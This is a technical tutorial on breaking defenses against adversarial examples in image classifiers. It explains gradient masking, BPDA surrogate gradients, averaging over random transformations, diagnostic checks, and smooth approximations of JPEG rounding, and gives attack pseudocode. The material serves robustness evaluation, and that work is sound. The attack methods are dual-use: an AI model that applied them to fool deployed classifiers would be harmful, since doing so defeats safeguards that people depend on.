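# Attacking non-differentiable and randomized defenses: surrogate gradients and averaging over random copies

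## Gradient attacks on classifiers and the defenses that disrupt them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, a faint, carefully computed pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence, while a person still sees a panda. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradient optimization reliably produces such inputs for both neural networks and simpler models. Researchers have proposed defenses ever since, and other researchers have broken many of them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports over 50 broken defenses from the top machine learning venues alone.

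Many of the broken defenses left the classifier's mistakes in place and only made the gradient useless for finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described this fault and three techniques for getting around it. The first uses a smooth approximation on the backward pass for any step that has no usable derivative. The second averages the gradient over many random runs of the defense. The third, meant for defenses that run a long loop, searches over a different set of variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem and judge it largely unsolved after a decade, with many evaluations still lacking rigor.

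### Budget, threat model and score

Write $c(x)$ for the class that a classifier assigns to an image $x$, and $y$ for the true label. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(x') \ne y.$$

In a targeted attack, the second condition is stricter because $c(x')$ must equal one particular wrong class. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on images measures it in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every color value by up to 8 of its 256 levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a budget of 0.5 is too large to be sensible, because the attacker can turn any image into a solid gray square and no classifier can do better than guess.

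Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within such a bound. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker is allowed to change and what the attacker knows. In the white-box threat model, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the architecture, the weights and the defense, except the random values that the defense will draw. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its whole design is public. If a defense resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, the attacker knows that range and the probability of each width, but not which width the defense will draw next. Carlini and colleagues consider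 this a fair secret because the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output would not be a fair secret, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. Some authors, including Gao, Shumailov and colleagues in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, count only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 380 of those correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is 38% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

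Either way the measured figure is an upper bound. For a deterministic classifier and $N$ test images, with $x'_i$ the image that the attack returns for $x_i$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[c(x')=y_i]\ \ \le\ \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c(x'_i)=y_i].$$

The left side is the true robust accuracy, which depends on every image within the budget. The right side depends only on the one image per input that a particular attack found. A better attack can therefore lower the right side without changing the left.

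### Projected gradient descent

Random guessing is a poor way to find these images. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Attackers therefore use gradients to guide the search. They choose a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label, and compute its gradient with respect to the image, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

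The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to descent on the negative loss.

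The sign function comes from the choice of norm. Call the gradient $g$, and ask which direction $v$, with no entry larger than 1 in size, increases the loss fastest. To first order the increase is $\sum_i v_i g_i$. Each term is largest when $v_i$ is $+1$ for a positive $g_i$ and $-1$ for a negative one, and that is $\mathrm{sgn}(g)$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back inside the budget, and for the $\ell_\infty$ norm this is only clipping: any pixel value beyond $x_i \pm \varepsilon$ goes back to that edge. (Implementations also clip to the valid range from 0 to 1.)

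If a pixel starts at 0.500 and its gradient stays positive, an attack with a step size of 0.010 and a budget of 0.031 moves it to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth step would move it to 0.540, but clipping to the budget returns it to 0.531. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of 40 moves the pixel as far as a gradient of 0.0004. If the gradient is exactly zero, the pixel does not move.

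The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. PGD takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget; Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as each attack needed to converge. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were ordinary ones with working gradients, so the conjecture doesn't cover defenses that tamper with gradients.

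### How one step spoils the whole gradient

A neural network is a chain of steps, each taking the previous step's output as its input. Backpropagation computes the gradient by running back along the chain and multiplying together the derivatives of all the steps:

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \nabla_{\text{out}} L,$$

where $J_i$ is the table of derivatives of step $i$. Since this is a product, a single bad factor is enough to ruin it.

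Rounding supplies such a factor. Rounded to one decimal, 0.503 and 0.504 both become 0.5, so this small change to the input doesn't change the output. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. If a rounding step lies anywhere on the only path from image to loss, the whole product is zero. PGD then returns its starting image, and a careless evaluator records something close to clean accuracy as robust accuracy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same problem in heavily quantized networks, which store their numbers in few bits to save memory rather than as a defense. These networks resist simple gradient attacks, but examples that an attacker computes on the full-precision version of the model often fool them.

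With a randomized defense, the gradient exists and may be correct, but only for one random draw. If the defense pads the image by a random amount before classifying it, the same pixel lands in a different place on the next run, so a change that raised the loss on the first run may lower it on the second.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is the general name for these defenses. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by its closest training examples.

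Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, use a thought experiment to explain why gradient masking fails. Take a classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and have it print only "airplane". Small changes to the image no longer change the output, so there is no gradient to follow. But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so it makes the same mistakes. The attacker has lost some information about where those mistakes are, but can recover it with a transfer attack, which involves training a smooth model, finding adversarial examples for that model, and trying them on the original.

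In the 2016 paper, attackers queried a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon and kept only the top label from each reply. They used 800 queries to train a logistic regression substitute, then computed adversarial examples on it with a large perturbation of 0.3. Amazon's model classified about 92% of clean digits correctly but misclassified 96% of the adversarial examples. Another test targeted a network trained to resist perturbations of size 0.15. At size 0.3, adversarial examples computed from the network's own gradient succeeded 10% of the time, while those computed on a substitute succeeded 39% of the time, even though the substitute's attacker knew less about the target. When the network was trained on perturbations of 0.3, both rates dropped to about 1%, so this kind of training does not always leave such a gap.

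Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for a special case of gradient masking, in which the design of the defense makes masking inevitable. Masking can also arise by accident, when training produces a network whose gradients point the wrong way. The paper distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients, each with a method for overcoming it.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation, but sometimes because of numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 into the same string, 1111110000. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense on the forward pass and uses a differentiable surrogate function only to compute the gradient.

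Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense randomizes the network or the input, for example by random resizing and padding. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over this randomness, which the attacker estimates from several runs at each step.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that feed a network's output back in as its input many times before classification. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before passing it to the classifier, is one example. Unrolled, the loop is an extremely deep network, so its gradient is a very long product of derivatives. If each of 1,000 passes scales the gradient by 0.9, the total factor is about $10^{-46}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. At 1.1 per pass, the factor is about $10^{41}$, which is too large to store. PGD ignores the gradient's size and uses only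 its sign, but this doesn't help in either case because the sign is lost too.

The remedy is reparameterization. Let $g$ be the loop and $f$ the classifier behind it. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and then searches over $z$ instead of over images, keeping $h(z)$ within the budget. The gradient of $f(h(z))$ doesn't pass through the loop. If the defense replaces each image with the nearest one that some image generator can produce, the generator can serve as $h$. An imprecise loop may still change such images, in which case the attacker can fall back on BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues also used on PixelDefend. If a defense is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the remedies.

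Public leaderboards simply refused entries with non-differentiable or random components. One of them, RobustBench, does this on the grounds that defenses outside its rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for defenses with proven robustness.

### What a failed attack proves

A defender who reports high robust accuracy is claiming that no attack within the threat model would lower it further. This claim is much harder to establish than to refute, because one stronger attack disproves it, while there are far too many permitted images to check them all. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the common CIFAR-10 test set, has 3,072 color values. If each value can change by up to 8/255, it can take 17 levels, unless it lies near black or white, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted images. A PGD run of 1,000 steps visits only 1,000 of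 them. Its result is informative only to the extent that the gradient led it toward the worst images, and a masked gradient can't be relied on to do that.

Even defenders who try hard to break their own work can overestimate its robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences. Nearly all had been tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defense after it was specified. All thirteen fell short of their reported accuracy under stronger attacks. Defenders can establish robustness by proving that no image within the budget changes the label, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Such proofs cover only the test images, and when Carlini and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, the levels they certified were far below what the best unproven defenses appeared to reach.

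Athalye and colleagues reject the argument, sometimes made by defenders, that a defense is robust if attacking it takes too long. Suppose two defenses are equally robust, but an adversarial example takes one second to compute against the first and ten seconds against the second. The second is no more robust, because the extra time doesn't change which images fool it. A white-box attacker works offline on a private copy of the model, and hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The extra work does matter for an attacker who can only query a remote system, and only a few times. According to Gao and colleagues, random preprocessing makes that attacker's work harder, but they found no evidence that it helps in the white-box setting.

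## Finding where a defense loses its gradient

### Auditing the defense step by step

Before building an attack, the attacker lists every operation between the input image and the loss, in order, and marks each one as differentiable, non-differentiable, random or a long loop. An operation can have more than one mark. The initial plan is to use BPDA for non-differentiable operations, EOT for random ones and reparameterization for long loops.

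A hypothetical defense resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, compresses it as a JPEG and passes it to an ordinary classifier that accepts any of these sizes.

| Step | Mark | Gradient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize: each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones | Differentiable, random | Correct for one width only | EOT |
| JPEG: convert colors, turn blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients | Differentiable | Exact | None needed |
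| JPEG: divide each coefficient by a table entry and round | Non-differentiable | Zero | BPDA |
| JPEG: decode back to pixels | Differentiable | Exact | None needed |
| Classifier | Differentiable | Exact, unless its outputs saturate | None, or a different loss |

Splitting JPEG into its steps shows that only the rounding loses the gradient. With a quantization table entry of 16, coefficients of 35 and 36 are both divided by 16 and rounded to 2, then decoded to 32.

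The marks are guesses until the attacker runs the code. If the same image gives different outputs on two runs, something is random. If the gradient is zero or computing it produces an error, something is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking with defense components removed and with the randomness fixed to one value. Suppose the attack reduces the bare classifier's accuracy to 0%, and does the same with the width fixed at 310 pixels, but leaves accuracy at 85% once JPEG is switched on. Then the gradient is being lost in the JPEG step, and averaging over random widths will not recover it.

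Another check compares the computed gradient with a slope measured directly. For a small step $\eta$ in a random direction $v$, the two sides of

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should agree. *DRIFT* (2025) used this check on a randomized defense, holding the random draws fixed across each comparison, and found typical mismatches between 0.001 and 0.01. The check catches a wrong backward pass, but it can miss rounding altogether. Between two jumps the computed gradient is zero and so is the measured slope, so they agree perfectly and neither helps the attacker.

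The classifier itself also needs checking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks that classify marks on ballots. The networks were so confident that their output probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's raw scores is the output probabilities minus the correct ones, so it is exactly zero when the rounded prediction is correct.

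The audit should check the code rather than rely on the paper. SABRE, a defense presented at a leading security conference in 2024, cleaned images before classification, and its paper described the whole system as differentiable. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that the evaluation code wrapped the cleaning step in BPDA, which replaced a useful exact gradient with a worse approximation. Removing the wrapper and running more attack steps reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The SABRE team then released a version with a supposedly differentiable rounding function, but its slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. A later release rounded its inputs to eight levels without smoothing. This made the gradient zero, and the defense appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 until Carlini removed the rounding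 during the attack.

### Five warning signs

Evaluators can often spot trouble from published numbers alone. Athalye and colleagues list five behaviors that suggest a masked gradient.

*One-step attacks beat iterative ones.* An iterative attack can take the same step as a one-step attack and then refine the result. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local optimum.

*Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.* A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run the black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse must be following misleading gradients. Transferred adversarial examples revealed this problem in thermometer encoding.

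*Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.* With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so any classifier's accuracy should drop to 0%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that unbounded PGD did not reduce accuracy to 0% against Adversarial Interpolation, a published training method.

*Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.* Adversarial examples usually fill a tiny part of the permitted region. If 100,000 random points include one and the gradient attack found none, that attack missed adversarial examples that are fairly common.

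*A larger budget does not help.* A budget of 16/255 permits every image that 8/255 permits, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should raise it clearly. On one of the ballot networks, the success rate went up and down as the budget grew.

SABRE's paper contained several of these signs. Accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after a single-step attack. On a speech dataset, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. At a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image solid gray, the paper reported 92.66% accuracy. The SABRE team replied that the gray-image argument is sound in theory but doesn't guarantee that any given attack will find such images. That is true, but it means the attack was too weak to support the 92.66% figure.

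*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results for a defense that passes these checks. Its accuracy was 76.81% under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps. It was 70.13% on transferred examples and 0% under an unbounded attack. Searching 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had failed to fool found no adversarial examples. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 lowered accuracy from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%.

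Comparing black-box and white-box attacks is less informative when a defense is randomized. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomized models, so they may do worse than a gradient attack that is itself failing. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomized defense had 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, a gradient-free method, and 76.63% under the randomized-defense version of AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks. The paper presents the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative. This is weak evidence, and the paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy.

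### Plotting a slice of the loss

A plot can show why a gradient attack is struggling. The evaluator picks two perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the space of images, and plots the loss

$$L(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2)$$

as a surface over a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, point $d_1$ toward an adversarial example and choose $d_2$ at random. An evaluator who has no adversarial example yet can use the gradient for $d_1$, as Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) do in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*.

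For a randomized defense, the evaluator plots the loss surface three times: with fresh randomness at every grid point, with one random draw fixed for the whole grid, and with the loss averaged over many draws at each point. If the surface is spiky with fresh randomness and much smoother with a fixed draw, as Zhang and colleagues found for their target, the randomness is the main obstacle. The averaged plot then shows roughly the surface that EOT will optimize over.

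If the frozen surface is still jagged, something other than randomness is making it so. The surface of the invented pipeline would still be jagged, because moving the image in almost any direction shifts thousands of JPEG coefficients, and each crosses its rounding threshold at a different place. Eustratiadis and colleagues found rough surfaces in six defenses, two of which used no randomness. They also point out that averaging over draws improves the estimate of the slope at one image but gives no information about the slope at neighboring images, so a surface can stay rough after averaging.

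It is easy to read too much into these plots, because each shows only two directions in the input space. For a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, that space has 268,203 dimensions.

### A unit test for the attack

All of these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test image they

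1. keep every layer of the defended network except the last;
2. draw 999 random points well inside the budget, and one point at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel has moved by the full $\varepsilon$;
3. train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other, skipping the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly;
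4. run the original attack, unchanged, on this new two-class network.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. A random search with a similar number of tries serves as a baseline. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the corner point.

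Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, all of which had been broken by stronger attacks or later were. The test flagged eleven of the thirteen. One attack scored only 0.04, which led them to find a bug that kept changing some of the network's normalization statistics during the attack. After they fixed the bug and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

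Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this because its two-class network initially labels every input correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

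The test flagged eleven of the thirteen original evaluations, which is a good detection rate. But all thirteen were weak, so the rate doesn't measure how often the test would flag a sound evaluation. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken their targets. A failing score therefore means that a stronger attack probably exists, but the measured accuracy may still be close to correct.

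### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators for monitoring the attack itself. Each is tied to a known fault and a repair.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or raises an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
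| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps still account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

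To measure instability, they draw 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and compute

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at each point. If the loss is 2.0 and differs by 0.3 on average at the nearby points, $V$ is 0.15 and the indicator triggers. Silent success is a plain programming fault, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of all four of the most widely used attack libraries.

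The indicators flagged all seven of the flawed evaluations that Pintor and colleagues examined and neither of the two sound ones. In the repaired evaluations, none of the seven defenses kept more than 9% accuracy. A direct attack on one defense, which used JPEG compression, left 85% accuracy and triggered the unavailable-gradients indicator. An attack on the network without JPEG left 74%, and most of its images fooled that network but not the full defense. Using a surrogate function on the backward pass and a better-chosen attack reduced accuracy to 1%.

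Six other models, most from the RobustBench leaderboard, are harder to interpret. Unconstrained attacks failed on at least some images for each model, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not produce a stronger attack to prove it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also tested one of the six, a model trained with extra unlabeled images. Its new package of attacks lowered the model's accuracy only from AutoAttack's 59.56% to 59.53%, so the failed unconstrained attacks don't seem to have indicated a large error for that model.

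### Defenses that pass every check

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs may not cover every masked gradient, and Carlini and colleagues describe their longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. Researchers have still often treated passing such checks as proof. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) concluded from them that its model was "truly robust", and *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents the five signs as a pass/fail table.

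*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In tests at a budget of 4/255, a network trained on adversarial examples kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD, and adding noise to its weights raised this to 60.60%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network kept only 44.50%, less than the network without noise. The defense probably passes the checklist because a gradient from a single draw is noisy but still roughly right, so more steps and larger budgets still strengthen the attack.

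Robustness can also look too high when no step of the defense breaks the gradient. Many attacks maximize the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the true class. Ma and colleagues show that the gradient of one score can outweigh that of the other and send the attack in a poor direction. Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.05% accuracy under PGD but 45.07% under an attack that first optimized the two scores separately. Ma and colleagues say that tests for obfuscated gradients can't detect this problem. That seems too strong, because one such test, unbounded PGD, did not always succeed against Adversarial Interpolation.

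Readable gradients are another tempting piece of evidence. When an attacker alters an image to push an ordinary network toward "cat", the image mostly fills with grain, but with some robust networks, cat-like features appear. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found this effect under two quite different ways of making a network robust and suggested that it may be general. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks to have such gradients, and measured significant gains in robustness.

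Readable gradients and robustness are related, but one doesn't guarantee the other. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks that were trained against very small perturbations and have readable gradients without high robustness. The defense that Zhang and colleagues attacked also had readable gradients, and standard techniques eliminated most of its claimed accuracy.

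## Replacing a non-differentiable step on the backward pass

BPDA is based on an earlier trick for training networks. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) examines ways to train networks containing neurons that output only 0 or 1. Like rounding, such a neuron has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton had suggested running the neuron normally but treating it on the backward pass as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. Bengio and colleagues called this the straight-through estimator.

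The straight-through estimator is biased. Its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily for several. Suppose a value affects the loss along two paths. On one, the neuron's average output has a slope of 0.05, and the later layers multiply that slope by 3. On the other, the slope is 0.25 and the later layers multiply it by −1. The true gradient is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. The estimator replaces both slopes with 1 and gets 3 − 1 = 2, which has the wrong sign.

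Bengio and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier in which 2,000 such neurons switched parts of the network on and off. The straight-through estimator still gave a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven methods they compared. The next best had 1.60%.

### The identity as a surrogate

Training uses the gradient to change the weights, while an attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image. Athalye and colleagues begin with defenses that put a preprocessor $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so that the whole system computes $f(g(x))$. A preprocessor that removes noise has to leave the image looking much as it did, or the classifier would stop recognizing it. So $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

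$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and applies that gradient to the original image.

For example, a defense might round each pixel of a two-pixel image to the nearest quarter and then compute the score $2a - b - 0.4$, where $a$ and $b$ are the rounded values. A positive score means the correct class. The image (0.40, 0.60) rounds to (0.50, 0.50) and scores 0.10. The true gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is zero. Replacing rounding with the identity on the backward pass gives a gradient of (2, −1), so an attacker tries to lower the score by decreasing the first pixel and increasing the second.

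| Steps of 0.01 | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.61) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.37, 0.63) | (0.25, 0.75) | −0.65 |

The attack changes the classification in three steps, using 0.03 of its budget of 0.05. The first two steps have no visible effect, so an attack that ended when the loss stopped improving would have failed. With a budget of 0.02, no attack could succeed, because every permitted image rounds to (0.50, 0.50). Rounding does protect some images against very small changes, and the surrogate function only lets the attacker find out which ones.

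A slope of 1 suits rounding because adding random noise first makes the rounded value equal the input on average. Suppose we add uniform random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to 2.3, then round to a whole number. The result is 3 with probability 30% and 2 with probability 70%, which averages to 2.3. The same holds for any other number, so the average output has a slope of exactly 1. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes image-compression research that uses this kind of noise in place of rounding during training. The match is exact only for the rounding step, since a nonlinear classifier applied afterwards doesn't preserve averages.

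### Any layer, with any surrogate

The general form of BPDA drops the requirement that the step leave its input nearly unchanged, and the step can sit anywhere in the network. If step $i$ has no useful derivative, the attacker chooses a differentiable function that approximates it and uses that function's derivatives $\tilde{J}_i$ in the backpropagation product:

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1^{\top} \cdots \tilde{J}_i^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \nabla_{\text{out}} L.$$

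The attacker evaluates every factor, including the replacement, at the values that the real defense produced on the forward pass. In code this takes one extra line, which *TAFIM* (2021), a method for protecting face photographs from manipulation, uses for the rounding in JPEG:

```
def step_with_surrogate(v):
    s = surrogate(v)                      # for the identity, s = v
    return s + detach(real_step(v) - s)

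x_adv = x
repeat T times:
    z = step_with_surrogate(before(x_adv))
    loss = L(after(z), y)
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(gradient of loss at x_adv)
    x_adv = clip x_adv to the budget and to [0, 1]
    if the real defense misclassifies x_adv: return x_adv
return x_adv
```

`before` and `after` are the parts of the system on either side of the step, and `detach` makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. The two copies of `s` cancel in the value, which leaves the output of the real step. Only the first copy contributes to the gradient.

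Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are slightly wrong. They also note that BPDA works on differentiable steps if a surrogate gives a more useful gradient than the real derivative.

### Why the real step stays on the forward pass

Athalye and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the non-differentiable step with the surrogate on both the forward and backward passes, then attacking the resulting smooth network. This failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

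Leaving out the rounding step on the forward pass can mislead the attacker, as it does with the two-pixel defense. Without rounding, the original image scores 2(0.40) − 0.60 − 0.4 = −0.20. The attacker would conclude that the classifier already gets the clean image wrong and would return it unchanged, even though the real defense still gives it a score of 0.10. More generally, an optimizer working on a simplified network can choose images whose loss is high only because the surrogate is inaccurate. With the real step on the forward pass, the later layers compute their gradients from the values they will actually receive, and the attacker can see when an image works.

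Replacing the step on both passes can succeed if the surrogate is close enough. *TAFIM* found that using a smooth approximation of rounding on both passes worked about as well as keeping the real rounding on the forward pass, or slightly better. Carlini's attack on SABRE also worked with the rounding removed during the attack. However the attacker computes the gradient, the final image has to go through the unmodified defense before it counts as a success.

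### Choosing a surrogate function

The identity is a good first choice for noise removal, mild compression and rounding because it needs no extra computation or tuning. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used it for the distortions that cameras and other sensing systems add to an image, with the aim of making physical adversarial examples less visible. The identity is a poor choice for steps that move pixels. If a defense mirrors the image, for example, the identity assigns the gradient for the left edge to the right edge. Mirroring doesn't need a replacement anyway, because its exact derivative is easy to compute.

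The attacker should replace as little as possible. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which adds perturbations to photographs to hinder their use in deepfakes, replaces only JPEG's rounding step with the identity on the backward pass and differentiates the rest exactly.

#### Smooth rounding

For JPEG, researchers have also tried surrogates whose slope depends on how close a value is to the point where it would round differently. Dividing a coefficient of 36 by a quantization table entry of 16 gives $x = 2.25$, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives $\lfloor x \rceil = 2$.

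| Surrogate for rounding | Slope at 2.0 | Slope at 2.25 | Slope near 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic: $\lfloor x\rceil + (x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Sine: $x - \sin(2\pi x)/2\pi$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourier series, 1 term | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourier series, 10 terms | 1 | −1 | 21 |

The cubic comes from *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017). It differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is largest near the points halfway between integers, where a small change in the input can change the rounded value. The cubic still jumps at those points, and its slope does not reflect those jumps. Shin and Song used it on both the forward and backward passes, then tested the resulting images with a real JPEG encoder. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the defense compressing each at quality 25 out of 100, accuracy was 60.2% without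 an attack. With an attack budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 52.0% when the attack ignored the compression and to 12.9% when it differentiated through the cubic version.

These images were specialized to one setting, and the classifier without JPEG still got 62.2% of them right. Shin and Song therefore combined gradients from several quality levels, which made the attack work in more settings but somewhat less well at each level. They report up to 691 times the success rate of the earlier method, but this figure compares 69.1% with 0.1%, and 0.1% is a single image in the test set.

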